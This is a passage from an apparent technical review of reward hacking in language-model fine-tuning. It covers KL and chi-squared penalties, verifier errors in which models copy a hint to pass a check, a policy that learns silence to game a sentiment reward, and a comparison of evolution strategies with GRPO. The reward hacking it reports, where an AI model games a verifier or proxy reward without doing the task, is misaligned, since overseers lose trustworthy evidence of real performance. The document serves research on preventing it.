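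That result requires the error to be independent of the true reward. In a counterexample from the same paper, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy has a large random error for responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 but none for the others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of the true reward. Even so, the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from responses in that range with large positive errors, and their true reward can't exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

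Their evidence on tails comes from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Samples of this size would probably miss a one-in-a-million response, but a direct search for high-scoring token sequences also found only modest rewards.

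The theorem shows that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. With 64 responses per prompt, GRPO would need about 16,000 groups on average to sample a one-in-a-million response once. GRPO also standardises rewards within each group, which limits the effect of an extreme reward. If 63 responses get the same reward and one gets a much higher reward, that response's advantage is about 7.9 whether its reward is 100 or a million. The theorem doesn't apply to a pass-or-fail verifier, because its rewards are bounded.

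Kwa and colleagues are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as adaptive β does. The policy can then raise its proxy reward by making its hacks more extreme, and they expect this to reduce quality. Clipping the scores would remove the heavy tail, but the clipped scores can be a poor measure of the goal when the true reward is also heavy-tailed. If a trading agent's profits are clipped, for example, its reward doesn't reflect the full size of its largest gains and losses.

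### Hacks that are already common

If half of the reference model's responses are hacks, a policy that always hacks can have a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats from the reference model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes an experiment close to this situation. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, giving a twelve-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two right and the rest wrong, so the model could pass the check by copying the hint, without solving the task.

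The researchers first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, using only 320 responses in total. These are the averages on test problems over five runs:

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacks among accepted responses | 56.2% | 97.8% |

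All five runs changed in the same directions. So did runs from a second starting mixture, in which correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

None of these runs used a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show one failing. But a penalty might have been small compared with the reward gained by hacking. Moving the shares of correct, hacked and rejected responses from the first column to the second requires a KL divergence of only about 0.8 nats. At β = 0.04, the penalty for that would be 0.03, compared with a gain of 0.30 in average reward.

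The penalized optimum would still have been much better than the trained model. On each prompt, it keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers, so correctness can't fall below its starting level of 30.5%. A penalty might have pulled training toward that optimum, but more than half of the accepted responses would probably still have been hacks.

The paper's analysis explains why training without a penalty doesn't keep those odds. In the simplest case, the policy chooses between one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, with a separate parameter for each. If p_C and p_H are the probabilities of the correct response and the hack, gradient ascent changes the log-odds of the hack against the correct response at the rate

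(1 − p_C − p_H)(p_H − p_C).

The more common accepted response gains on the other, and gains faster as its lead grows. In a language model, shared parameters can strengthen or weaken this effect. The researchers also simulated a simpler policy, varying the initial share of accepted responses that were hacks. At 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

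The starting model hacked so often because the researchers had trained it to. Developers would normally try to avoid that, but they may not always succeed, since a few hacking examples were enough to teach a model to hack in *Countdown-Code*.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also proves that no correction based only on the verifier and the policy can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. Swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" on the accepted responses would leave the rewards, the KL penalty and every update unchanged. A guarantee therefore requires some outside information about correctness, but a small amount can help a lot. When the researchers checked a random quarter of accepted responses, about 72 per run, and used the results to push the policy away from hacks, correctness reached 95.2%.

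### When the reference model is an imitator

A reference model usually begins as an imitator of human writing. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that matches the imitator exactly, and so takes the action 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the person.

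Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, an approach called Solomonoff induction. Each hypothesis is a program, and its prior weight halves with every extra bit of length. We can add a clause to a hypothesis that has predicted the person well: if event E happens, pursue the reward from then on. If E has never happened, the two versions have made identical predictions, so the data can't favor the original over the altered version. If the clause takes k bits, the altered version keeps at least 2^(−k) times the weight of the original.

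A policy that waits for E and then pursues the reward therefore has a KL divergence of at most about 0.69k nats from the imitator. With a 20-bit clause (k = 20), that is about 14 nats over the policy's whole lifetime, however long. The person's actual habits don't matter, because the imitator has never seen what the person does after E. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly.

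No real language model is an imitator of this kind. The clause must also describe the reward, and describing a learned reward model with billions of parameters could take so many bits that the bound would be useless. The argument is strongest when the goal has a short description, such as maximising the sum of observed rewards.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. A policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral, which was also the reference model, wrote the student's. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive each student reply was. They couldn't find a fixed KL penalty that worked, because each one either stopped the policy from learning or had no effect once the policy found a good strategy. So they built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation.

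With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and the teacher's silence left room for many such replies. The policy used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the policy stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original model's conversations over the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons, and over the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

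These budgets average only 0.04 to 0.08 nats per token, which looks very strict. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat policy was silent about as often and the 20-nat policy more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the total KL divergence instead of the average per token. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch to a simple pattern with little KL divergence. It doesn't test whether high-reward strategies are usually simple, and it used only three runs with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little.

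Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the person it imitates would act, and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis gives it. If three hypotheses put an action at 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator puts it at 0%. The leftover probability goes to asking a human for help. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so a KL limit measured from the imitator also holds for the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this for a language model, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward model applies similar caution to the reward, which is easier to implement.

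### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), and the logarithm makes very large increases in probability cheap. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · [π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1.

Raising an event's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100 and a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. In the heavy-tailed column of the earlier table, KL falls from 0.08 to 0.0017 while chi-squared rises from 100 to 10,000. A policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most σ√χ², where σ is the quantity's standard deviation under the reference model. Errors with finite variance, even heavy-tailed ones, therefore can't produce a large proxy reward at a small chi-squared divergence.

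With a chi-squared penalty, a response's optimal probability grows linearly with its reward above a cutoff, instead of exponentially. In the three-answer example, about 95% of responses are then good and 5% are hacks at β = 0.05, while good answers never exceed 21% under the KL penalty. With the chi-squared penalty, the hack overtakes the good answer only when β falls to about 0.004, which leaves much more room for error in choosing β. This advantage depends on the hack being much rarer than the good answer in the reference model.

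Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a guarantee from the same idea. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r, above zero, under the reference policy. Measure each reward's gain in its own standard deviations. The proxy's gain is r times the true gain, plus a contribution from error of at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

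With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the true reward must rise by at least one standard deviation. If the divergence is 25 instead, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. A high correlation isn't enough to prevent hacking. In the three-answer example the correlation is 0.88, yet the policy under the KL penalty at β = 0.5 hacks 93% of the time.

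Laidlaw and colleagues also changed what the penalty compares. Ordinary penalties compare the actions the two policies choose in each situation, while theirs compares how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there. This matters for a car controller, for example, because a slight change in steering can take the car somewhere very different. They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and learning from human feedback. In all four, penalties on the situations reached gave a higher true reward than penalties on choices alone. Chi-squared was less sensitive to β than KL and often gave a higher true reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on situations would still be vulnerable to heavy tails.

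Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach chi-squared from the limits of preference data. If a policy uses a response 1,000 times as often as the reference model, it relies heavily on a kind of response that the data rarely covers. The average probability ratio, which is the chi-squared divergence plus 1, measures this reliance. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the implied reward β log(π/π_ref) with

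β[π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)].

To make a response 100 times as likely, the implied reward must rise by 4.6β under DPO and by about 104β under χPO. Huang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, χPO can compete with any policy that the data covers well, even if the data covers other policies badly. DPO has no such guarantee. They still assume that the preferences reflect the true reward, so χPO protects against too little data but not against labelers who consistently prefer the wrong thing.

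A chi-squared penalty can also be too strict. Chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so Xu and colleagues' successful policy, with a KL divergence of 114 nats, would have a chi-squared divergence above 10⁴⁹. The penalty also does little about hacks that are already common. For example, the shift towards copied hints in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* requires a chi-squared divergence of only about 1.4.

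### Staying within the reward model's training data

Another approach is to check whether the reward model's training data contains similar text, instead of measuring distance from the starting model. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained their reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in its training data. If the policy writes a token that this data doesn't support, their method, BSPO, gives it the lowest possible value. Supported tokens carry no penalty, however unlikely they were under the starting model.

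To check that the proxy's scores are unreliable for responses containing unsupported tokens, they used a larger "gold" reward model as the true reward, as Gao and colleagues had. They paired each response produced during training with the starting model's response to the same prompt. The proxy and gold models ranked 75.9% of pairs the same way when the response from training contained only supported tokens, but only 58.1%, not far above chance, when it contained unsupported ones.

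Dai and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B against proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. With BSPO, the gold reward kept rising for all three, while most of the other methods overoptimized. Under ordinary PPO, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply as the gold reward fell. They also compared BSPO with KL penalties of several strengths. The KL-penalized policies began to overoptimize at smaller distances from the starting model than BSPO reached without overoptimizing.

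The method can't correct a mistake that the reward model makes on familiar text, such as a preference for length. Neural networks also rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, so someone must choose a cutoff for "unsupported", which could be as hard to set as β. Finally, the method relies on the reward model's training data. A rule-based verifier has none, so the method can't identify the responses on which the verifier is likely to be wrong.

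## How do evolution strategies fine-tune a language model?

Evolution strategies (ES) fine-tune a language model by trying small random changes to its parameters, then moving the parameters towards the changes that scored well. Unlike penalties and better reward models, which change the training objective, ES changes how training searches for better parameters.

### One iteration

Qiu and colleagues use a simple version of the algorithm. Each iteration starts from the current parameters θ and has five steps:

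1. Draw N noise vectors, ε_1 to ε_N. Each contains one random number for every parameter in the model, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Multiply each vector by the noise scale σ and add it to θ, which gives N slightly different models.
3. Let every perturbed model answer the training prompts, and record its average reward R_n.
4. Standardise the N rewards as GRPO does within a group, which gives each model a z-score, Z_n.
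5. Update the parameters, with a learning rate of α:

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Z_n ε_n.

Here is an invented example with four perturbed models. The last two columns follow a single parameter:

| Model | Reward | Z-score | Noise on the parameter | Z-score × noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | +1.62 | +0.8 | +1.30 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | −0.65 | +0.3 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.97 | −0.5 | +0.49 |

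The last column averages 0.40, so a learning rate of 0.0005 raises the parameter by 0.0002. Model 1 scored well with a higher value of this parameter and model 4 scored badly with a lower one, so both raise it. Model 2 earned the average reward, so its noise has no effect. ES updates every other parameter using the same z-scores but that parameter's own noise. It then discards all four models and makes new ones by adding new noise to the updated parameters.

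As in GRPO, standardising the rewards limits the influence of one extreme reward. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) notes that some earlier versions of ES used the ranking of the rewards instead, which ignores how far apart they are.

### What the update maximises

ES doesn't directly maximise R(θ), the reward of the current model. It maximises the average reward of a cloud of models around it:

J_σ(θ) = average of R(θ + σε) over the noise ε.

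The gradient of this average, which Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, use to analyse ES, is

∇J_σ(θ) = (1/σ) · average of R(θ + σε) ε.

ES estimates the average on the right from N samples. Qiu and colleagues fold the constant 1/σ into the learning rate.

When σ is small and the reward changes smoothly, R(θ + σε) is approximately R(θ) + σ(g · ε), where g is the ordinary gradient of the reward. Multiplying by ε/σ gives R(θ)ε/σ, which averages to zero because the noise has a mean of zero, plus (g · ε)ε, which averages to g because the noise on each parameter is independent and has a variance of 1. The expected update therefore points along g. If R is the expected reward over sampled responses, policy-gradient methods estimate this gradient too. Standardising the rewards changes the length of the expected step but not its direction.

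With a larger σ, averaging over perturbed models lets ES improve a reward that changes in jumps. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 if a certain parameter is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The ordinary gradient is zero on both sides of the threshold, so it gives no direction. But if the parameter is one σ below the threshold, 16% of the perturbed models earn the reward, and at the threshold half of them do. The average reward rises smoothly, so ES can follow it. Language-model rewards often jump like this, because a tiny change in the parameters can change one token and then the rest of the answer. This example doesn't show whether averaging also discourages reward hacking.

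### Where the randomness enters

In GRPO, the parameters stay fixed while the model generates a group of responses, and each token is sampled at random. ES instead adds random noise to the parameters before generation begins, and each perturbed model keeps the same noise for every token of every response. With 200 prompts and 30 responses to each, GRPO gets 6,000 separate rewards and compares those for the same prompt. ES with 30 perturbed models also generates 6,000 responses, but it averages the rewards for each model, which leaves 30 scores.

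GRPO also needs backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to find the parameter changes that make a response more likely. This requires memory for intermediate results, gradients and the optimizer's own records. ES needs only the rewards and the noise, and *Hyper-ES* (2026) cites a tenfold reduction in GPU memory. However, *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard ES often takes many GPU-hours.

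ES could include a KL penalty in each perturbed model's reward. ES never differentiates the penalty, so an unbiased estimate of it would be enough, and there would be no need to choose between putting it in the reward and putting it in the loss, a choice that matters a lot in GRPO.

### Fitting the search into memory

At two bytes per number, one noise vector for a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, so 30 vectors would take up 420 gigabytes. Qiu and colleagues store only the random seed for each vector, a single number from which the computer can regenerate exactly the same noise. The program generates each vector three times, once each to perturb the model, restore it and compute the update.

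It also adds the noise to the model in place, one layer at a time, so it needs extra memory for only one layer's noise. After scoring the perturbed model, it subtracts the same noise to restore the original weights. GPUs can score different perturbed models in parallel, exchanging only seeds and rewards instead of gradients with billions of entries.

The perturbed models use greedy decoding, so they always choose the most likely next token. Any difference in reward between two of them therefore comes from their parameters, not from random sampling. ES and GRPO also have slightly different objectives in these experiments as a result, because ES improves the reward of the greedy response while GRPO improves the average reward over sampled responses.

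### From 10,000 perturbed models to 30

In 1965, Rechenberg described the original evolution strategy, which compared a single parent with a single altered copy and kept the better one (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*). Later versions moved the parent by a weighted sum of all the copies. Salimans and colleagues (2017) scaled this approach to deep networks for games and simulated control, where it performed about as well as reinforcement learning.

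That work and its successors used 10,000 or more perturbed models per iteration, according to Qiu and colleagues, although the networks had at most a few million parameters. Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that a population of 30 could fine-tune all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion. This was despite a 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues, which had found that the complexity of searching over parameters grows with the square of their number. Qiu's team later used ES with a population of 50 to train a 14-billion-parameter model on abstract visual puzzles, raising its accuracy from 0.2% to 29.5%. They deliberately left out common refinements, such as the Adam optimizer and testing each noise vector in both directions.

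Other researchers have reduced the size of the search or the compute it needs. ESSA, a method by Korotyshova and colleagues (2025), starts with supervised training of LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's weights. According to *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), ESSA then splits each adapter into fixed directions and their strengths, and uses an evolution strategy to tune only the strengths.

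*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* introduces EGGROLL, which perturbs whole weight matrices but builds the noise for each from two thin matrices. At rank 1, the noise for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The perturbed models can also share most of their computation, because (W + σab^T)x equals Wx + σa(b · x), and Wx uses only the unperturbed weights. These savings make large populations practical. The paper found that pretraining needs large populations, so the success of small ones may depend on starting from a pretrained model.

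### Why is a population of 30 enough?

Thirty random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Dailey and colleagues calculate that for each unit the update moves along the gradient, it moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions. *Hyper-ES* makes a similar geometric argument that ordinary ES is "ineffective and unstable" for language models, and searches only among combinations of directions already known to be useful. Since ordinary ES has worked in several experiments, most of the irrelevant movement must do little harm.

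Liang and colleagues propose that only a few directions affect the reward much, and that their number doesn't grow in proportion to the model's size. Many different perturbations can then help, because each only has to move the right way along those few directions. This fits with an earlier finding by Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), that adjusting a small number of combined parameters can work as well as adjusting all of them. *Neural Thickets* (2026) likewise describes directions that improve the model as dense around pretrained weights.

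To test their idea, Liang and colleagues tried 240 perturbations of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On three benchmarks, the improvement from the best of N perturbations levelled off at N = 30 to 40 for every model size. This is good evidence that helpful perturbations don't become rarer in larger models. The number 30 itself is less informative because, as the researchers acknowledge, the best of N random draws usually shows diminishing returns.

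ES can improve a model even when none of the perturbed models beats the current one. Dailey and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Partway through training, all 30 perturbed models were doing worse than the current model, yet the updates kept improving it. Random vectors in so many dimensions have almost exactly the same length, so perturbing the model lowers its score by a similar amount each time. Standardising the scores removes this shared loss, and the remaining differences show which directions are better.

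In their simplified model of the reward, the expected improvement from one update is approximately

αs − α²c / (2N).

Here s is the benefit of moving along the gradient, and c is the total curvature, which determines the harm from moving in other directions. Only the harm depends on the population size N. Suppose that αs is 1 and α²c/2 is 10. A population of 5 then makes the model worse by 1, and a population of 10 leaves it unchanged. The gain is 0.67 with 30 and 0.99 with 1,000, so a population of 30 already gets most of the benefit. In the Sudoku experiment, the measured improvement levelled off at around 30.

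With a smaller σ, more of the perturbed models beat the current one, but training made less progress. At σ = 0.0001, small irregularities in the reward hid the differences between good and bad directions. At σ = 0.001, the differences were large enough to measure.

The reward also affects how large a population ES needs. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested noise vectors in pairs, adding each vector to the parameters and subtracting it. When the reward only counts correct answers, the two models in a pair can tie, and the pair then doesn't show which direction to move the parameters. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with 16 problems per batch, 19% of pairs tied. Two pairs would both tie in only about 4% of updates, but training with two pairs still collapsed.

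The cause was the standardisation. With only two values, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, so a tiny accidental difference produces as large a step as a real one. Without standardisation, two pairs were enough to avoid collapse for all three model sizes on both tasks, and accuracy improved in every case except the smallest model on mathematics.

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that standardising improved training in a test with a larger population. They also found that larger models lost less when the population was reduced. Cutting it from 64 to 16 lowered the training reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 0.003 for one with 3 billion. However, the larger model was already close to the maximum reward, which left less room for a difference.

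### How well does it learn?

ES is competitive with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Qiu and colleagues used ES to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 53.0% on MATH500, a standard test. Three ES versions scored between 76.6% and 80.6%, compared with 78.0% to 80.6% for three published reinforcement-learning models. The researchers chose the ES versions partly by their scores on the test benchmarks, so the ES results may be inflated.

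Ba and colleagues compared ES and GRPO with equal computation, which allowed 32 perturbed models for ES and 8 responses per prompt for GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and averaged its results over four mathematics benchmarks. GRPO improved the accuracy of a single response more, raising it from 47.7% to 52.9%, compared with 49.9% for ES. ES did slightly better when the model had 32 tries, raising the chance of at least one correct response from 77.4% to 78.9%, compared with 78.0% for GRPO.

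Results on Countdown conflict. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, ES beat PPO and every version of GRPO on all seven models. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested two of the same models and found GRPO ahead on both:

| | ES, Qiu and colleagues | Best GRPO version, Qiu and colleagues | ES, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
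|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 31.0% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Both teams used 200 training problems and the same population, noise scale and learning rate for ES. On Llama, ES performed about equally well in both papers, but GRPO's accuracy was more than twice as high in Abdi and colleagues' paper, so the disagreement about that model is mostly about GRPO. Abdi and colleagues generated 30 responses per prompt and reported the highest accuracy during training. Qiu and colleagues' best GRPO runs used 8 per prompt and stopped after a fixed total number of responses. On Qwen, both methods did better in Abdi and colleagues' paper, which also found that using the model's usual chat format for prompts helped ES. Neither paper isolates the cause of these differences, but the gap between the two GRPO setups on Llama is larger than any gap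 between ES and the best GRPO version in Qiu and colleagues' results.

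## Did evolution strategies hack the reward less than reinforcement learning?

The main evidence is the brevity experiment, in which GRPO sometimes hacked the reward and ES never did. That experiment consisted of a few training runs with a reward that measured only length. The Countdown and mathematics results show how well ES learns but reveal little about reward hacking.

### The brevity experiment

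Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on two prompts, the sum 3 + 5 and "If all birds can fly and penguins are birds, can penguins fly", to which the target answer was "No". The reward depended only on the difference in character count between the response and the target. The second target is arguably wrong, since the premises imply that penguins can fly, but this hardly matters because "Yes" is only one character longer than "No".

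Both methods trained on the same number of responses per prompt. In each of 1,000 iterations, GRPO sampled 30 responses per prompt, and ES collected one response per prompt from each of 30 perturbed models. The researchers repeated every setting with four random seeds. They ran GRPO with no KL penalty and with ten values of β between 0.01 and 1, for a total of 44 runs. They ran ES at three noise scales, always without a penalty, for a total of 12 runs.

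They then tested the models on eight new questions, such as the capital of France and 15% of 200, sampling 20 responses to each. They rescaled the rewards so that a response of exactly the right length scores 1 and one that is 2,000 characters off scores 0. A difference of 0.01 is 20 characters.

These are the results for the settings with an average reward above 0.85, with standard deviations across runs:

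| | Reward | Characters from target | KL (nats) | Any hacked runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 266 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 258 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 178 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 238 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 222 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
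| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 162 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

The hacks were the short strings of meaningless symbols described earlier, and a β of 0.0167 was enough to prevent them. The table's averages leave out the hacked runs, so the first two rows cover only the GRPO runs that did not hack the reward.

ES was also much more consistent between runs. The standard deviation of its reward was 8 to 16 characters, compared with 76 to 124 for GRPO. Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO's standard deviation was 15.5 times as high, which is the largest GRPO value divided by the smallest ES value. Dividing the average GRPO value by the average ES value gives about 9.

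Some of the variation in GRPO's results is plainly noise. With β = 0.0278, which lies between two values in the table, GRPO didn't reach an average reward of 0.85. It is hard to see why that penalty would work worse than both a weaker and a stronger one.

### More reward for less KL

Qiu and colleagues also saved each model every 200 iterations and plotted its reward against its KL divergence from the starting model. For each method, they drew a Pareto frontier, the line through the models that no other model beats on both measures. The ES frontier had a higher reward at every level of KL divergence.

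The table also shows ES matching GRPO's reward with less KL divergence. ES with σ = 0.001 earned about the same reward as GRPO with β = 0.0464, with a fifth of the KL divergence, and ES with σ = 0.0015 earned about the same as GRPO with β = 0.0167, with half the KL divergence. With only four runs per setting, each of these KL differences is slightly less than two standard errors, so neither is conclusive alone. The frontier strengthens the case, because ES came out ahead even though GRPO had almost four times as many settings, and so more chances to produce an unusually good model.

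This result is surprising because ES has no KL penalty. If GRPO had reached the optimum of its penalized objective, ES could not have beaten it on the training prompts. GRPO therefore probably fell well short of that optimum. However, the researchers measured the frontier on new questions, so ES may simply have generalized better.

ES had the better frontier because it shortened the responses with less change to the model's behaviour. That doesn't imply less hacking, since the GRPO runs with β = 0.0167 had the highest average KL divergence in the table and none of them hacked.

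### How many runs hacked?

Qiu and colleagues don't give the number of hacked runs, but we can infer from the table that between two and four of the eight GRPO runs at β = 0 and β = 0.01 hacked the reward, compared with none of the eight ES runs in the table. GRPO had four runs at each of these β values, and at least one in each group hacked. At least two in each group did not, because the standard deviation across the runs that didn't hack is above zero, which requires at least two runs.

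If the optimizer made no difference and the hacked runs were spread at random over these 16, the chance that all of them would be GRPO runs is 23% with two hacked runs, 10% with three, and 4% with four. The result therefore favors ES, but chance could explain it. Even if ES hacked the reward in a quarter of its runs, eight clean runs in a row would happen about 10% of the time. Luck is a little less likely because the ES rewards are consistent, which suggests that its runs seem to reach similar results.

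The comparison also depends on which GRPO runs we choose. Qiu and colleagues report no hacking in any of the 36 GRPO runs with β of 0.0167 or higher, so ES hacked less than GRPO only when GRPO's KL penalty was small or absent. The practical advantage of ES was that nobody had to find the right β. Qiu and colleagues expect the right value to differ between problems and to require an extensive search.

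### Was the comparison made at equal reward?

A model can avoid hacking simply by learning less, as Li and colleagues' models did at β = 1. Learning less does not explain why ES avoided hacking, since its rewards were as high as those of the GRPO runs in the table. Qiu and colleagues make the same point when they compare ES with GRPO at the two lowest β values.

But those GRPO averages exclude the runs that hacked, so we don't know how much reward the hacked models earned. It could have been much more. A model that answered each of the eight test questions with a single symbol would miss the target length by only 1.9 characters on average and earn a reward of 0.999, compared with 0.919 for the best ES setting. ES matched the reward of GRPO models that hadn't hacked, but we don't know whether it would have avoided hacking at the rewards where GRPO hacked.

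Leaving out the hacked runs probably lowered the average KL divergence for GRPO, because a model that prints nonsense is usually far from its starting point. This would explain why GRPO has a lower KL divergence in the table without a penalty than with one. The table therefore probably understates ES's advantage in KL divergence over the two settings that hacked.

The reward scale makes the models look closer to the goal than they were. The target answers to the test questions average about three characters, so a reward of 0.889 corresponds to an average response of roughly 225 characters, or about 40 words. Response lengths may have varied a lot, since eight responses of exactly the right length and a ninth that is 2,000 characters too long would also average 0.889. The ES rewards clustered near 1, so the typical response was probably short and a minority were very long. The models still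 had plenty of reward left to gain, and overoptimization tends to appear late in training.

Pushing ES harder also seems to increase the KL divergence. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.0015, along with the learning rate, brought responses 60 characters closer to the target but tripled the KL divergence. Qiu and colleagues didn't test a larger σ in this experiment, so we don't know whether ES-trained models would eventually have produced symbols.

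GRPO's learning rate could also explain part of the difference. Qiu and colleagues also tried four learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. At the lowest two, the model's rewards stayed close to the starting model's. At 4 × 10⁻⁶, they rose when β was 0 or 0.01, though not as far as with ES. Only the highest rate, which the main experiment used, brought GRPO's average reward above 0.85. They note that a high learning rate with a low β often breaks the model, so the hacking may come partly from large, unstable updates. A longer run at a lower learning rate would test this, but all the runs had the same number of iterations.

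### What counted as a hack

Qiu and colleagues evaluated the models by average reward and KL divergence. Neither measures whether answers are correct, although all eight test questions have known answers. They identified hacking by the nonsensical symbols the models produced, so a short but wrong answer, such as "Rome" for the capital of France, would not have counted as hacking.

The ES models probably make few such errors, because their KL divergence is low. If the starting model answers "Rome" once in 10,000 attempts, a model that always answers "Rome" has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats on that question. An average of 0.27 nats allows few such answers, though 0.81 allows more. Qiu and colleagues also report that KL divergence correlates strongly with question-answering performance, but an accuracy score would have been much more direct evidence. It would also have shown whether the GRPO models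 that avoided symbols were answering correctly.

The hack in this experiment also earned no more reward than an honest answer. Many hacks earn more than honest work, as the negative-answer trick did in Li and colleagues' experiment. ES might avoid a hack that earns no extra reward but still adopt one that does.

Other limitations apply equally to both methods, so they don't explain why GRPO hacked the reward and ES didn't, but they limit how far the result generalizes. The experiment used a single model, two training prompts and eight easy test questions. Its reward was a simple, exact length rule, whereas a learned reward model has errors in many unpredictable places. An optimizer that avoids symbols under the length rule may behave quite differently with a learned reward model.

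### From one task to a general claim

The paper's conclusion makes the suitably narrow claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking "in fine-tuning for conciseness". The claim is broader elsewhere. The abstract of the conference version by Qiu and colleagues lists "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among the general advantages of ES, and the impact statement names it as one of two main ways the work could affect society. A poster by Qiu and colleagues repeats the claim, and its only evidence on hacking is the conciseness results.

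*What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026), a post from Cognizant AI Lab, the lab behind the research, says that later results on mathematics and puzzles show ES remains effective on harder tasks while keeping its core advantages, including less reward hacking. But those experiments measured accuracy. The mathematics training rewarded correct answers, and the test benchmarks scored much the same thing. The results show that ES can learn from a fairly reliable reward, but comparing reward hacking requires a reward that differs from the real goal and a separate measure of that goal.

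Summaries by other people have also changed the result. The forum post *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* says that ES produced a couple of hacked responses, far fewer than reinforcement learning, but Qiu and colleagues report none from ES.

### Evolution strategies with a learned reward model

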